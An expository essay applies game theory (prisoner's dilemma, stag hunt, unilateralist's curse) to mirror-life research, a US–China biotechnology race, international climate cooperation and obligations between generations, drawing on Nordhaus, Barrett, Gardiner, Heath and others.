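In December 2024 the biologist Kate Adamala and 37 colleagues published *Confronting risks of mirror life* in *Science*. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and all known life uses the same form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Adamala and colleagues warned that the immune defences of people, animals and plants might largely fail to recognise one, and that it might spread without natural enemies. They asked scientists not to create mirror bacteria, and funders not to support such work, unless strong new evidence showed that it would be safe.

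Nobody could make a mirror bacterium at the time, and Adamala and colleagues thought it would take at least a decade. Some of them had been working towards mirror cells, so they were giving up research that might have made them famous. Few others had invested enough in such research to lose much by agreeing. Researchers also want mirror-image molecules for medicines, because the body breaks them down slowly, but they can make these molecules without creating a living mirror cell.

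Anyone who accepts the warning about mirror organisms has almost no reason to race, because the first laboratory to succeed would face the same danger as everyone else. In the terms of the AGI model, the harm is so large compared with the prize that a laboratory does best to hold back if its rival does. Holding back is probably still the best choice if the rival goes ahead, since a second mirror organism could add to the danger.

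The remaining risk comes mainly from people who reject the warning or want to do harm. This makes mirror life a much better example of the unilateralist's curse than of a prisoner's dilemma. Adamala and colleagues used the first remedy that Bostrom and colleagues propose by publishing their reasoning long before anyone could act alone. If this reduces each capable laboratory's chance of misjudging the danger from 10% to 1%, the chance that at least one of ten goes ahead falls from 65% to about 10%.

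The call has no legal force, and neither does the precautionary global moratorium that UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended in 2025. Scientists have disagreed mostly about which research to restrict. Ting Zhu, who makes mirror-image molecules at Westlake University in China, argued in *Nature* in 2025 that mirror life remains a distant prospect and that fear of it should not stop research on the molecules. Scientists would give up little at present under a ban on whole mirror organisms, but the closer a ban came to the useful molecules, the more they would gain by ignoring it.

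### A national biotechnology race

In April 2025 the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which the US Congress had set up, reported that China was close to dominating the field. The commissioners said the United States had about three years to respond and asked for at least $15 billion of public spending over five years. They predicted a breakthrough comparable to the arrival of ChatGPT and warned that, if China achieved it first, the United States would never catch up. They recommended both speeding up American innovation and slowing China down.

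Congress adopted part of this programme in December 2025, when it passed a version of the BIOSECURE Act as part of the annual defence law. The act limits federal agencies' purchases from certain foreign biotechnology companies and from contractors that rely on them.

Most of the commission's evidence concerns investment, manufacturing, research and supply chains. It shows that China has become a strong competitor and that America depends on Chinese suppliers for some medicines and services. A government could reasonably worry that China would cut off those supplies in a conflict. It could respond by finding other suppliers, which would not make any experiment more dangerous.

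Even a large first-mover advantage would not make drug development a dilemma over safety. In the race to AGI, speed exposes both countries to a catastrophe. A country that develops a cancer drug first may earn most of the profits, but patients in the other country can usually buy the drug, and nobody is worse off because it exists. The two governments might still waste money by matching each other's subsidies, which could be a prisoner's dilemma.

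Clinical trials come closer to a trade-off between speed and safety. If American regulators shortened their reviews to keep up with China, they might let more dangerous drugs through. The people at risk would mostly be American patients and volunteers, so a government that cared about them would have its own reason to keep the reviews from becoming too lax, even without an agreement with China. Nixon likewise gave up biological weapons without waiting for other countries to agree.

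Research that might start a pandemic could create a real dilemma over safety, since an escaped pathogen would not stay in one country. American policy on this research became more cautious in 2025. In May, a month after the commission reported, President Trump ordered an end to federal funding in China and other countries of concern for dangerous gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more harmful. He also suspended such funding at home until officials had written a stricter policy. A government that believed it had to match China in every kind of biotechnology would have been more likely to exempt its own laboratories.

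## Climate change as a dilemma among countries

Carbon dioxide spreads throughout the atmosphere, so a ton from one country does the same damage as a ton from any other. A country that cuts its emissions therefore pays the whole cost of the cuts but shares the benefit with the rest of the world. Barrett (1999) groups climate change with tuna overfishing and damage to the ozone layer as problems that, in their basic form, resemble a prisoner's dilemma.

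### What a country pays and what it gets

Suppose there are ten identical countries, and each ton of carbon dioxide does $5 of damage in each country, or $50 in total. Each country can avoid emitting one ton at a cost of $20.

| | The other nine cut | The other nine keep emitting |
|---|---|---|
| You cut | $30 | −$15 |
| You keep emitting | $45 | $0 |

Each country is $15 better off if it keeps emitting, whatever the others do. But if all ten keep emitting, each gets nothing, while each could have had $30 if all ten had cut their emissions.

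Countries in the model still make some cuts. If a country can avoid a ton for $4, it will do so even if it acts alone, because this saves it $5 of damage. Each country therefore behaves as if it had a carbon price (a charge on each ton of emissions) of $5, although the world would gain from every cut that costs less than $50. Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, generalizes this. If damage is proportional to the size of a country's economy, a country that counts only its own losses will choose a carbon price equal to its share of the world economy times the worldwide damage per ton (the efficient price). With ten equal countries, each would choose 10% of the efficient price, and with countries of their actual sizes, the average is about 12%.

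If the damage is worse than people thought, some cuts are no longer part of the dilemma. If each ton did $1,000 of damage, each of the ten countries would bear $100 of it and would make the $20 cut whatever the others did. Cutting would be its dominant strategy, as giving up biological weapons was for the United States in 1969. The countries would still be in a prisoner's dilemma over cuts that cost between $100 and $1,000 a ton.

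### Why treaties stay small or shallow

All ten countries would gain from a treaty that set the price at $50, but there is no world government to enforce it. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) studied treaties that countries would keep out of self-interest. In both of his models, such treaties improve little on having no treaty when many countries share the resource.

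The ten-country example can show why. Suppose, as Nordhaus does, that the cost of cutting emissions rises with the square of the cut, and that members of a treaty choose the carbon price that is best for them as a group. Two members would set it at $10, three at $15, and so on. A country that leaves goes back to $5, and the remaining members lower their price to suit the smaller group. In the next table, one unit is what a country gains from its own cuts when it acts alone.

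| Members | Their carbon price | Payoff if you stay | Payoff if you leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $10 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | $15 | 9 | 9 |
| 4 | $20 | 16 | 19 |
| 10 | $50 | 100 | 163 |

If ten countries all joined a climate treaty, everyone would be far better off than with no treaty, but each member would do better still by leaving while the other nine kept to it. Only treaties with two or three members are stable. Nordhaus finds that ten identical countries would end up in five pairs, with an average carbon price one fifth of the efficient level. A treaty can have many more members if it requires little more of them than they would have done anyway.

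In a repeated game, the members could threaten to abandon their own cuts if anyone cheated. Barrett's second model is a repeated game, but it rules out threats that the members would later want to renegotiate. Suppose one country cheats in the example of the $20 cut. The other nine each get $25 if they carry on without it, and nothing if they all stop. They would probably agree to carry on, so the threat to stop would not deter a country that expected this.

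The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits on rich countries' emissions but had no penalty for staying out. Nordhaus tested it in a model of 15 countries and regions, starting with the countries that originally had binding limits and letting each region leave or join according to its own interests. Every simulation ended with no cooperation. In reality, the United States never ratified the protocol and Canada withdrew from it.

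### Tariffs on those who stay out

Nordhaus proposed a "climate club" as a way out of the dilemma. Members would agree on a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on all imports from countries outside the club, regardless of how much carbon was emitted in making them.

In one of his examples, the club's carbon price is $25, all the other rich countries have joined, and the United States is deciding whether to follow. Without a tariff, it is $8.2 billion a year better off staying out, but with a 4% tariff on outsiders, it is $44.1 billion better off joining. Much of that gain comes from the tariffs it would collect from the remaining outsiders. Even without that revenue, it would gain $7.4 billion by joining, because its own exports would escape the tariff.

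Nordhaus simulated clubs with four carbon prices and tariffs from 0% to 10%. No region joined when the tariff was zero.

| Carbon price | Cut in emissions if all join | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 9% | All or nearly all join at a tariff of 2% to 3% |
| $25 | 18% | All or nearly all join at a tariff of 2% to 3% |
| $50 | 36% | Over 90% of the possible gain at a tariff of 5% |
| $100 | 72% | Little gain except at the highest tariffs, and some stay out even at 10% |

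The club works less well at high carbon prices because the cost of membership rises steeply with the price, while the cost of facing the tariff does not. At medium tariffs, a club with a $100 target would achieve a lower average carbon price worldwide than one with a $50 target, because most countries would stay out of the $100 club and pay the tariff.

A small tariff is a more credible threat than an end to cuts because, in the model, it benefits the countries that impose it. That would change if outsiders retaliated with tariffs of their own. Nordhaus assumes that countries would first amend trade law to allow the tariff and forbid retaliation, and he warns that the scheme could endanger the open trading system. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008), Barrett also argued that a climate treaty must enforce participation as well as compliance, but he doubted that strong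 trade restrictions would be credible or legitimate. He recommended separate, linked agreements instead, some of them for individual gases. In 2016, countries took this approach to hydrofluorocarbons, powerful greenhouse gases used in refrigerators, by adding them to the Montreal Protocol. That treaty protects the ozone layer and restricts trade with countries that haven't joined it.

The European Union has adopted a narrower measure. Since January 2026, importers of steel, cement, aluminium and a few other goods have owed a charge on the carbon emitted in making them. Nordhaus expected such charges to do little to bring countries into a climate agreement, because most emissions come from things countries do not export. The United States, for instance, exports less than 1% of its electricity. But the EU deducts any carbon price already paid abroad, which gives exporting countries some reason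 to charge for carbon themselves and keep the money.

Countries can also use trade penalties to discourage others from cutting emissions. In October 2025, members of the International Maritime Organization, the UN body that regulates shipping, were due to adopt a charge on ships' emissions. The United States threatened the measure's supporters with tariffs, port fees and visa restrictions, and the members voted to postpone the decision for a year. Nordhaus's model does not include countries that would accept economic losses to stop others from forming a climate club.

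### A danger threshold that everyone can see

Every ton does the same damage in these models. If the climate instead has a tipping point, the game can become a stag hunt. Suppose that passing the tipping point would cost each of ten countries 30, and that avoiding it takes 100 units of cuts in total, at a cost of 1 per unit. If every country supplies 10 units, none gains by supplying less, because it would save at most 10 and lose 30. If the other nine do nothing, a country would have to spend 100 to prevent a loss of 30, so it does nothing too.

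Now suppose the countries know only that the threshold lies somewhere between 50 and 150 units, with every point equally likely. Once they have made 50 units of cuts, each further unit lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That unit costs the country that makes it 1 and is worth only 0.3 to that country, though it is worth 3 to all ten together, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma again. If scientists could narrow the range to less than 30 units, say from 90 to 110, each unit within it would be worth more than 1 to the country that made the cut, and the game would be a stag hunt again.

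Manfred Milinski and colleagues ran the first experiment of this kind in 2008. Six players each received €40 and could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached €120, the players kept whatever they had not contributed, and the fund paid for a newspaper advertisement about climate change. If it fell short, they had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing their remaining money.

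| Chance of loss | Each keeps if all give €20 | Each expects if nobody gives | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

The low success rates at 50% and 10% were not failures of cooperation, at least judged by the players' own earnings. At 10%, a group did best by contributing nothing. It is harder to explain why half the groups failed at 90%, where every player had a strong interest in success. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* notes that most of these groups missed the target narrowly. That is the worst possible result, because the players contributed and then probably lost the rest of their money.

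One likely reason is that the game also resembles chicken. If one player gives nothing, the other five can still save the group by giving €24 each. They would keep €16, which is better than the €4 or less they could expect if the group failed. Each player can therefore hold out in the hope that somebody else will pay. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* repeated the experiment with players who started with €20 to €60, and found that they did not share the effort fairly.

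In Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg's *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), groups of ten players proposed a collective target, and each player announced a pledge before contributing. When the players knew the threshold, they were nearly certain to coordinate on it. Not knowing how large the loss would be made little difference. When they knew the size of the loss but not the threshold, cooperation collapsed. Players who knew the threshold mostly pledged what they had proposed and contributed what they had pledged, but when the threshold was uncertain, they pledged less than they had proposed and contributed even less.

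In a second experiment, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, varied the degree of uncertainty. Groups often avoided the disaster when uncertainty was below a certain level, like the 30 units in the example, but almost never when it was above that level. A modest improvement in climate science might therefore change nothing if uncertainty remained too high. Still, according to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, players contribute more when they fear a threshold they cannot locate than when they face only gradual damage.

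Real countries probably face far too much uncertainty about climate thresholds for the threat of crossing one to make them cooperate. Estimates of the warming that would eventually melt the Greenland ice sheet range from below 1°C to about 3°C, and even if scientists knew the exact temperature, they would be unsure how many tons of emissions would cause that much warming. The Paris Agreement of 2015 resembles the experiments with an uncertain threshold, because countries agreed to keep warming well below 2°C but pledged cuts too small to do it.

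Real countries can also protect themselves instead of contributing, for example by building sea walls. *The private solution trap in collective action problems across 34 nations* (Malthouse et al., 2026) adds an option of this kind to the usual choice between contributing and free-riding. In the ten-country example, a rich country that could avoid its own loss by spending 8 on sea walls would choose that over supplying 10 units of cuts. The other nine would then have to make up the missing cuts or suffer the disaster.

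### Free-riding or domestic conflict

In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020), Aklin and Mildenberger argue that free-riding does not explain what governments have done about climate change. They reviewed statistics, archives and interviews with officials to test two predictions they drew from the free-riding theory. The first is that governments make their climate policies depend on what other countries do, and the second is that they do little until a treaty prevents others from free-riding. They found weak support for both. In a passage quoted in IP Quarterly's *Why US-China Rivalry Can Actually Help Fight Climate Change*, they write that governments adopt climate policies "regardless of what other countries do", with or without such a treaty.

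Some researchers think that climate policy depends mainly on conflict within countries. A carbon price hurts coal miners, oil companies and the regions that depend on them, and it helps firms that sell clean energy. Policy then changes when one side gains power, for instance when a government that relies on mining regions loses an election. On this view, politicians who complain about foreign free-riders may simply be defending domestic industries. In 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. The objection to exemptions sounds like a fear of free-riding, while the objection to economic harm sounds like a defence of domestic interests.

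Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment*, reply that neither prediction follows from standard models of free-riding, so the evidence cannot count against those models. The example with a $5 carbon price supports them on both points. Each country makes only the cuts that cost less than $5, whatever other countries do, because for every other cut its dominant strategy is to emit. It also makes those cuts without a treaty. A world of perfect free-riders would have many climate policies that did not depend on what other countries did.

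This is a good reply, but it makes free-riding harder to detect. If neither unconditional policies nor policies adopted without a treaty count against the theory, its defenders need to say what evidence would. Aklin and Mildenberger answered the reply in 2023 with *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics*.

The level of the carbon price is one possible test of the free-riding theory. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated the worldwide damage from a ton of carbon dioxide at about $190. The European Union has roughly a sixth of the world economy, so by Nordhaus's rule it should choose a price of about $32. In 2025 the price in its carbon market was mostly between €60 and €85. The EU therefore seems to do more than a pure free-rider would, at least in the industries the market covers. Europeans may care about people elsewhere,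 or expect some other benefit, such as less dependence on imported gas. But the price is still far below $190, as the free-riding theory predicts.

The two explanations are also compatible. Domestic conflict may explain why some countries do more than others, and free-riding may explain why nearly all of them do too little. A government may weigh the interests of its miners against those of its solar firms and still ignore the damage its emissions do abroad. If foreigners could vote in its elections, it would probably choose a higher carbon price.

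### After the United States left the Paris Agreement

President Trump ordered the United States out of the Paris Agreement on his first day back in office in January 2025, and the exit took effect a year later. In January 2026 he announced that the country would also leave the UN climate convention, under which countries negotiated the agreement. Theories differ on how other countries will respond.

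| Theory | Expected response to less American effort |
|---|---|
| Free-riding, if every ton does the same damage | No change |
| Free-riding, if the first cuts are the most valuable | Other countries do more |
| Conditional cooperation, as in a repeated game | Other countries do less |
| Domestic conflict | Depends on politics in each country |

Evidence from earlier changes in American policy does not suggest that other countries do less when the United States does more. *Learning and Free-Riding in International Climate Policymaking* (Melnick, 2025) examined climate laws in 199 countries and the EU around the US elections of 2016 and 2020. After Donald Trump's victory in 2016, other countries passed slightly fewer laws, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. After Joe Biden's victory in 2020, a country's chance of passing a climate law in a given month rose by about 7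 percentage points, compared with an average of about 12%.

Melnick also found that countries tend to pass more laws, and stricter ones, after other countries have done so. He attributes this to governments learning from each other. If a country invests heavily in clean energy, others infer that it expects the investment to be worthwhile, and become more willing to invest themselves. He does not treat this pattern as proof of cause and effect. The result for 2020 could also be explained by the large spending plans many governments were then writing to recover from the pandemic.

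*Does the World Free Ride on US Pledges to Reduce Greenhouse Gas* finds that other countries' pledged cuts under the Paris Agreement add up to between 2.5 and 10.8 times the American pledge. The study takes this as a sign that American policy can prompt pledges elsewhere. But the rest of the world emits roughly seven times as much as the United States, so the ratio would be about seven even if every country had independently chosen the same percentage cut.

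In the year between Trump's order and the exit, no other country left the agreement. China promised in September 2025 to bring its emissions 7% to 10% below their peak by 2035, its first pledge of an absolute cut. The EU agreed to cut emissions by 90% from 1990 levels by 2040, but it allowed foreign credits to count for up to 5 percentage points of the cut and postponed a new carbon market for heating and road fuel. Canada abolished its carbon tax on consumers, and New Zealand lowered its target for methane, most of which comes from farm animals.

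Domestic conflict seems to explain these retreats better than retaliation does. Canada's tax had been unpopular with voters long before Trump returned, and New Zealand's farmers had campaigned against the methane target for years. European industries did complain about competitors who paid less for carbon, but they had made the same complaint while the United States was in the agreement. It is too early to draw a firm conclusion, because governments plan climate policies years ahead and many had expected the exit. So far, though, the exit has not caused the general collapse we would expect if each country cut emissions only on condition that the others did.

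The public may not respond to conditional promises on climate. Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger (2023), in *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, ran three experiments in ten countries with high emissions. Unconditional pledges by other countries raised public support for climate action, but promises to act if others did too had no such effect, even though such promises should reassure players in a stag hunt.

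### The race to make clean technology cheap

While governments negotiated over emissions cuts, several competed to build the industries that make those cuts cheaper. From 2000 Germany guaranteed high prices for solar power, which created a large market for panels. Chinese manufacturers expanded to supply it, with help from their own government, and China now makes more than 80% of the world's panels. The price of a panel has fallen by about a fifth each time total production has doubled. At that rate, ten doublings reduce the price to 11% of its starting level. Battery prices have fallen in a similar way, which has made electric cars competitive.

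In the example at the start of this section, each country refused to spend $20 to avoid emitting a ton because it would save itself only $5 of damage. If cheaper solar panels lower the cost to $4, every country makes the cut without a treaty or a tariff. If the cost falls below zero, so that solar power is cheaper than coal, a country will switch even if it cares nothing about the climate. Pakistan imported about 17 gigawatts of solar panels in 2024, mostly because households and businesses wanted cheaper and more reliable electricity.

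The governments in this race wanted export industries, jobs and less dependence on imported fuel. IP Quarterly argues that rivalry between the United States and China can therefore help the climate. A country that tries to outdo its rival in batteries makes it cheaper for everyone, including the rival, to cut emissions.

Whether a race leaves countries better or worse off depends on how each country's speed affects the others. In the earlier example of ten actors, each one that raced gained 3 but took 1 from everyone, itself included. Suppose that racing instead adds 1 to everyone's payoff, because it makes a useful product cheaper. Racing is still dominant, but if all ten race, each now gets 3 + 10 = 13 instead of −7, so the game is a deadlock. First-mover advantage and national rivalry can be as strong in a race to make solar panels as in a race to AGI, but haste in making solar panels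 does not expose other countries to a shared hazard.

The benefit to other countries depends on trade. A country gains from its rival's cheap solar panels only if it can buy them or copy the methods used to make them. In 2024 the United States raised its tariff on Chinese electric cars to 100%, and the EU added duties of up to 35%. Both wanted to protect their own carmakers, and the American government also cited security risks. Falling behind does harm a country's industry and security, but the tariffs meant to limit that harm keep clean cars expensive.

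Countries can still free-ride by leaving others to develop new technologies, so that they race too little. Suppose that a new technology costs its developer 3 more than it earns from sales, but is worth 1 to each of the ten countries, including the developer. A country that develops one loses 2, so none does, although each would gain 7 if every country developed a different one. German consumers paid much of the early cost of making solar power cheap, through a surcharge on their electricity bills, and other countries got cheaper panels without paying the surcharge. Governments would need to agree to speed up the development of technologies that are still at that early stage, such as steelmaking without coal.

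Countries still face the dilemma even when clean energy is cheap. China leads the world in solar power, but in 2024 it began building more coal power capacity than in any year since 2015. When some countries switch away from fossil fuels, the price of those fuels tends to fall, which encourages others to burn more. Some sources of emissions, such as cement, long flights and cattle, still have no substitute that a country would choose on price alone.

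## Climate change as a dilemma between generations

Models of climate change as a dilemma among countries usually treat each country as a single actor that looks after its present and future citizens. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner rejects this assumption. He thinks governments mostly serve the people alive now, who enjoy the cheap energy from fossil fuels, while later generations suffer most of the damage. If he is right, countries could overcome free-riding completely and still agree on a treaty that harms people born later.

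In the earlier example of ten countries, each ton of carbon dioxide did $50 of damage worldwide. Suppose only $15 of that damage falls on people alive now. If governments cared only about their current citizens and could enforce a treaty perfectly, they would set the carbon price at $15. This would solve the dilemma between countries, but they would not make the cuts that cost between $15 and $50 a ton. Gardiner (2006), in *A Perfect Moral Storm*, therefore warns that a government's efforts to reach a climate treaty are not evidence that it wants to protect future people.

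### The pure intergenerational problem

Gardiner introduced what he calls the pure intergenerational problem in 2003. He imagines a series of generations that never overlap, each of which decides whether to pollute. Polluting benefits the generation that does it and harms those that follow. He makes two claims about this series:

- Almost every generation would rather that all of them restrained themselves than that all of them polluted.
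- Each generation, when its turn comes, does better by polluting, whatever the others do.

Suppose that polluting raises a generation's payoff by 1 and lowers the next generation's by 3. Each generation's payoff then depends on its own choice and the previous generation's.

| | Previous generation restrained | Previous generation polluted |
|---|---|---|
| You restrain | 0 | −3 |
| You pollute | 1 | −2 |

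These payoffs are ordered as in a prisoner's dilemma, with T = 1, R = 0, P = −2 and S = −3. If every generation pollutes, each one after the first gets −2 instead of the 0 it would have had if all had shown restraint, but each still gains 1 by polluting.

Unlike later generations, the first inherits no damage, so it gets 1 if everyone pollutes and 0 if everyone shows restraint. It would therefore refuse to sign an enforceable agreement to restrain pollution, whereas all the players in a prisoner's dilemma would sign an enforceable agreement to cooperate.

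The harm also runs in only one direction, from earlier generations to later ones. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player's restraint benefits the other, so they have something to trade. The fifth generation depends on what the fourth did, but its own restraint helps only the sixth, so it cannot offer the fourth anything in return for a cleaner world.

According to Gardiner, once the first generation pollutes, later ones have no reason to restrain themselves. In this example, they would have no selfish reason to do so even if the first generation had held back, because any damage a generation inherits is already done when it chooses. If the fourth generation restrained itself out of kindness, the fifth would start at 0 and could still raise its payoff to 1 by polluting.

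Generations that never coexist cannot set up an institution that punishes cheating, as countries in a prisoner's dilemma can try to do. In *Prisoner's Dilemmas, intergenerational asymmetry, and climate change ethics*, MacLean (2015) points out that because future people do not exist, they cannot bargain with us, reciprocate, or compensate, reward or punish us.

### Why repetition does not help

When the same players meet repeatedly, the threat of a renewed race can restrain them, but each generation in Gardiner's model plays only once. Even if the second generation could announce in advance that it would pollute if the first did, the first would have no reason to heed the threat, because carrying it out would harm the third generation after the first was dead.

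The losses accumulate because every new generation faces the same temptation. If ten generations in a row pollute, the first gains 1 and the other nine lose 2 each, a net loss of 17. Gardiner adds that delay makes the problem harder to solve. A generation that keeps building coal plants and pipelines raises the cost of giving up fossil fuels for its successors, so they have more to gain by continuing to pollute.

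### An arms race between generations

Gardiner also describes how one generation could force another to do harm. If the present generation lets the climate pass a dangerous threshold, a later generation might be able to protect itself only by emitting even more. It might be morally entitled to do so in self-defence, although its emissions would harm the generations after it. Those generations might then have to defend themselves in the same way. Gardiner raised the possibility of an "intergenerational arms race" in the title of a 2006 workshop paper.

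Suppose a generation inherits damage of 10 and could avoid 6 of it by burning more fuel to run air conditioners, purify seawater and build sea walls. It gains 6 by polluting, whereas its ancestors gained 1. Even people who would have given up a gain of 1 for their descendants might not give up 6. Countries in an arms race arm against rivals that could attack them, whereas each generation here defends itself against harm done by people who are already dead, and passes new harm on to people who have done nothing.

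### Moral corruption

Gardiner thinks these temptations also distort how people reason about climate change, a problem he calls moral corruption. It includes unreasonable doubt about the science, complacency, hypocrisy and selective attention to whatever seems to excuse delay.

He suspects that selective attention partly explains why the prisoner's dilemma between countries is a popular model of climate change. The model draws attention to foreign free-riders and scientific uncertainty, both of which can serve as reasons to wait. It also assumes that each government already represents its future citizens, which hides their complaint against the living. The living can negotiate a weak treaty, celebrate it as a great achievement and never admit, even to themselves, that they are exploiting their position.

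This suspicion is hard to test because free-riding among countries would also lead to weak treaties. A weak treaty therefore does not show that governments are neglecting the future.

### How much of the cost comes later

In Gardiner's model, polluting benefits the living and the damage comes later. He cites the climate scientist David Archer's estimate that 17% to 33% of the carbon from fossil fuels will still be in the atmosphere after a thousand years. Later research suggests that the first effects come sooner than Gardiner thought. Katharine Ricke and Ken Caldeira estimated in 2014 that the warming from an emission of carbon dioxide peaks after about ten years. People therefore suffer some of the harm from their own emissions, but most of it still falls on later generations because the warming lasts for centuries and ice sheets melt slowly.

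The philosopher Darrel Moellendorf challenges the other half of the assumption, because cheap renewable energy can let people alive today cut emissions without a sacrifice. In the example, a generation would no longer gain 1 by polluting.

In *Intergenerational Tyranny and Capitalist Markets*, Fritsch (2026) replies that investors look for profits, not cheap energy, and that fossil fuels often remain more profitable. Emissions have risen since the Paris Agreement, and a 2023 UN report found that governments planned to produce about twice as much fossil fuel as is consistent with limiting warming to 1.5°C. Fritsch also cites an International Monetary Fund estimate that fossil fuels received $7 trillion in subsidies in 2022. Most of that sum is the cost of pollution and other harms that fuel users do not pay for, not money from governments.

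This reply shows that low prices are not enough to end the use of fossil fuels. But if most living people would gain from clean energy and fossil fuel companies are blocking it, the conflict is partly among people alive today, not only between generations. Fritsch accepts Gardiner's account of the conflict between generations and wants it to include the power of these companies.

### Generations that overlap

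Real generations overlap, so the young can reward or punish the old. David Gauthier relied on this overlap in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), where he tried to derive morality from self-interest. He argued that rational people would commit to cooperating with anyone who had made the same commitment, and so would avoid mutual defection in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma.

Kevin Sauvé objected in 1995 that this solution fails between generations. If each generation will save for the next only when earlier generations saved too, none will ever start. Gauthier himself held that everyone deals with people older and younger than themselves, and that these dealings form a chain from the distant past to the distant future.

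*Mutual Advantage Contractarianism and Future Generations* (Arrhenius, 1999) illustrates the idea with a family. You want your daughter to look after you in old age. She will later need care from a nephew who is not yet born, and he will provide it only if he has £10,000 in the bank. If you spend the money instead of leaving it to him, your daughter will save for her own old age instead of looking after you. The nephew can therefore punish you, in a sense, even if you die before he is born.

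In *Intergenerational Cooperation and Distributive Justice*, Heath (1997) turned this chain into a repeated game. Arrhenius gives a simplified version in which people live for four periods of twenty years, so four generations are alive at any time. They can farm a field together. If x of them cooperate, each cooperator gets 2x and anyone who shirks gets 2x + 3, so each gets 3 if nobody cooperates.

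People in their last period shirk, because nobody can punish them afterwards. The other three cooperate as long as nobody has shirked before their last period. Each person then gets 6 in each of their first three periods and 9 in the last, a total of 27. Someone who shirks in their first period gets 7. Cooperation then ends, and they get 3 in each of their remaining three periods, a total of 16.

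Now suppose that the people alive in the first period could use a fertiliser that raises their harvest but permanently ruins the soil by the fifth period. Heath reasons backwards from the fifth period, when nobody will cooperate. People in the fourth period therefore have no future cooperation to protect and will shirk. The same is then true in the third, and so on back to the first. The people who used the fertiliser would get 3 instead of 6 or more, so using it would be a mistake. Heath concludes that every generation holds an effective threat over all earlier ones.

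### Harm that the chain does not prevent

Arrhenius doubts that real people reason backwards in this way. He also shows that the threat works only if the damage ends cooperation permanently. If the soil is useless in the fifth period but recovers in the sixth, people still have future cooperation to protect, and most of them keep cooperating. The next table adds up the payoffs in his example from the first period onwards.

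| Generation | Without the fertiliser | With the fertiliser |
|---|---|---|
| In its last period when people use it | 9 | 12 |
| With two periods left | 15 | 18 |
| With three periods left | 21 | 24 |
| With four periods left | 27 | 28 |
| Born one period later | 27 | 22 |
| Born two periods later | 27 | 22 |
| Born three periods later | 27 | 22 |
| Born four periods later | 27 | 24 |

Everyone alive when the choice is made gains, and the next four generations lose. The generation in the sixth period could then use the fertiliser again.

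The threat can also fail to deter permanent damage. If the fertiliser left later generations only slightly better off cooperating, they would still cooperate. Heath suggests that the generations could find a fair arrangement by asking what they would have agreed to in an imaginary bargain. Arrhenius replies that the moral basis of the arrangement would then be the imaginary bargain rather than self-interest.

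Climate change is more like these cases than like Heath's ruined field. People in a much hotter world would still benefit from trading with each other and looking after their parents. They would have no reason to stop cooperating merely because their ancestors had polluted, so fear of losing that cooperation gives people today little reason to cut emissions.

### Pensions as a chain of cooperation

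Heath later developed his account through the example of pensions, and *Intergenerational and intragenerational cooperation* (Heath, 2025) returns to that example. Workers pay for the pensions of retired people because they expect the next generation of workers to pay for theirs. Nobody gets anything back from the people they helped, but everyone has a reason to keep the system going, and it can include generations that never meet.

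Such a chain can also break down because people expect it to. In his 1997 article, Heath wrote that some baby boomers wanted to leave Canada's public pension plan. They had paid in so little that they expected younger people to refuse to cover the shortfall, which gave them a reason to leave before that happened.

The same kind of chain could in principle protect the climate. Suppose that support in old age is worth 5 to a generation, and that the young give it only to people who did not pollute. A polluter would gain 1 and lose 5. The young would keep to this rule if they expected to lose their own support for breaking it. Everyone would then restrain themselves out of self-interest. But the young could also pay pensions to everyone and ignore pollution. This is an equilibrium too, and it is much closer to what happens, since no country makes pensions depend on past emissions.

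*Climate Change, Intergenerational Fairness, and the Promises and Pitfalls of Artificial Intelligence* (Hauser, 2025) reviews research on cooperation between generations. The economist Antonio Rangel proved in 2003 that self-interest can sustain cooperation between overlapping generations, but only under strong assumptions. In an experiment published in 2024, overlap helped people cooperate, but their reasons included altruism as well as the hope of getting something back.

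### Concern for descendants

A payoff includes everything a player cares about, and most people care about their children. In the first example, a generation that gives its successor's losses more than a third of the weight it gives its own will restrain itself, because it then counts the harm of 3 as more than 1, and it no longer faces the pure intergenerational problem. According to *The Pure Intergenerational Problem and the UNESCO Decade of Education* (Vladimirova, 2014), Gardiner accepts in his 2011 book that the problem rarely if ever occurs in its pure form, and that any practical solution has to draw on altruism.

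However, people may care less about more distant descendants. Suppose they give their children's losses half the weight of their own, their grandchildren's a quarter, and so on. If the harm of 3 falls on their children, they count it as 1.5 and do not pollute. If it falls on their grandchildren, they count it as 0.75 and pollute. Vladimirova reports Gardiner's observation that politicians who speak of future generations mostly mean children and grandchildren. Many of the worst effects of climate change will fall on later generations.

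### Borrowing from the future

The philosopher John Broome argues that the living could cut emissions without sacrifice if they paid for the cuts by leaving their descendants less of other things, for instance by investing less in roads and factories or by running up public debt. In the example, both generations are better off if the present one restrains itself and takes 1.5 from the next. The present generation ends up with 1.5 instead of the 1 it would get by polluting, and the next loses 1.5 instead of 3. On this view, the living can take compensation from future people even though, as MacLean rightly says, future people cannot offer it.

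Broome thinks it would be fairer for people alive today to bear the cost, since they are doing the harm. But he recommends borrowing because he thinks people are more likely to agree to it.

Gardiner replied in 2017 that this amounts to extortion. A generation that expects payment for not harming its successors could charge them almost 3, which would leave them hardly any better off than if it had polluted. It could charge even more if it first planned to do more harm. Future people could not refuse or negotiate the terms.

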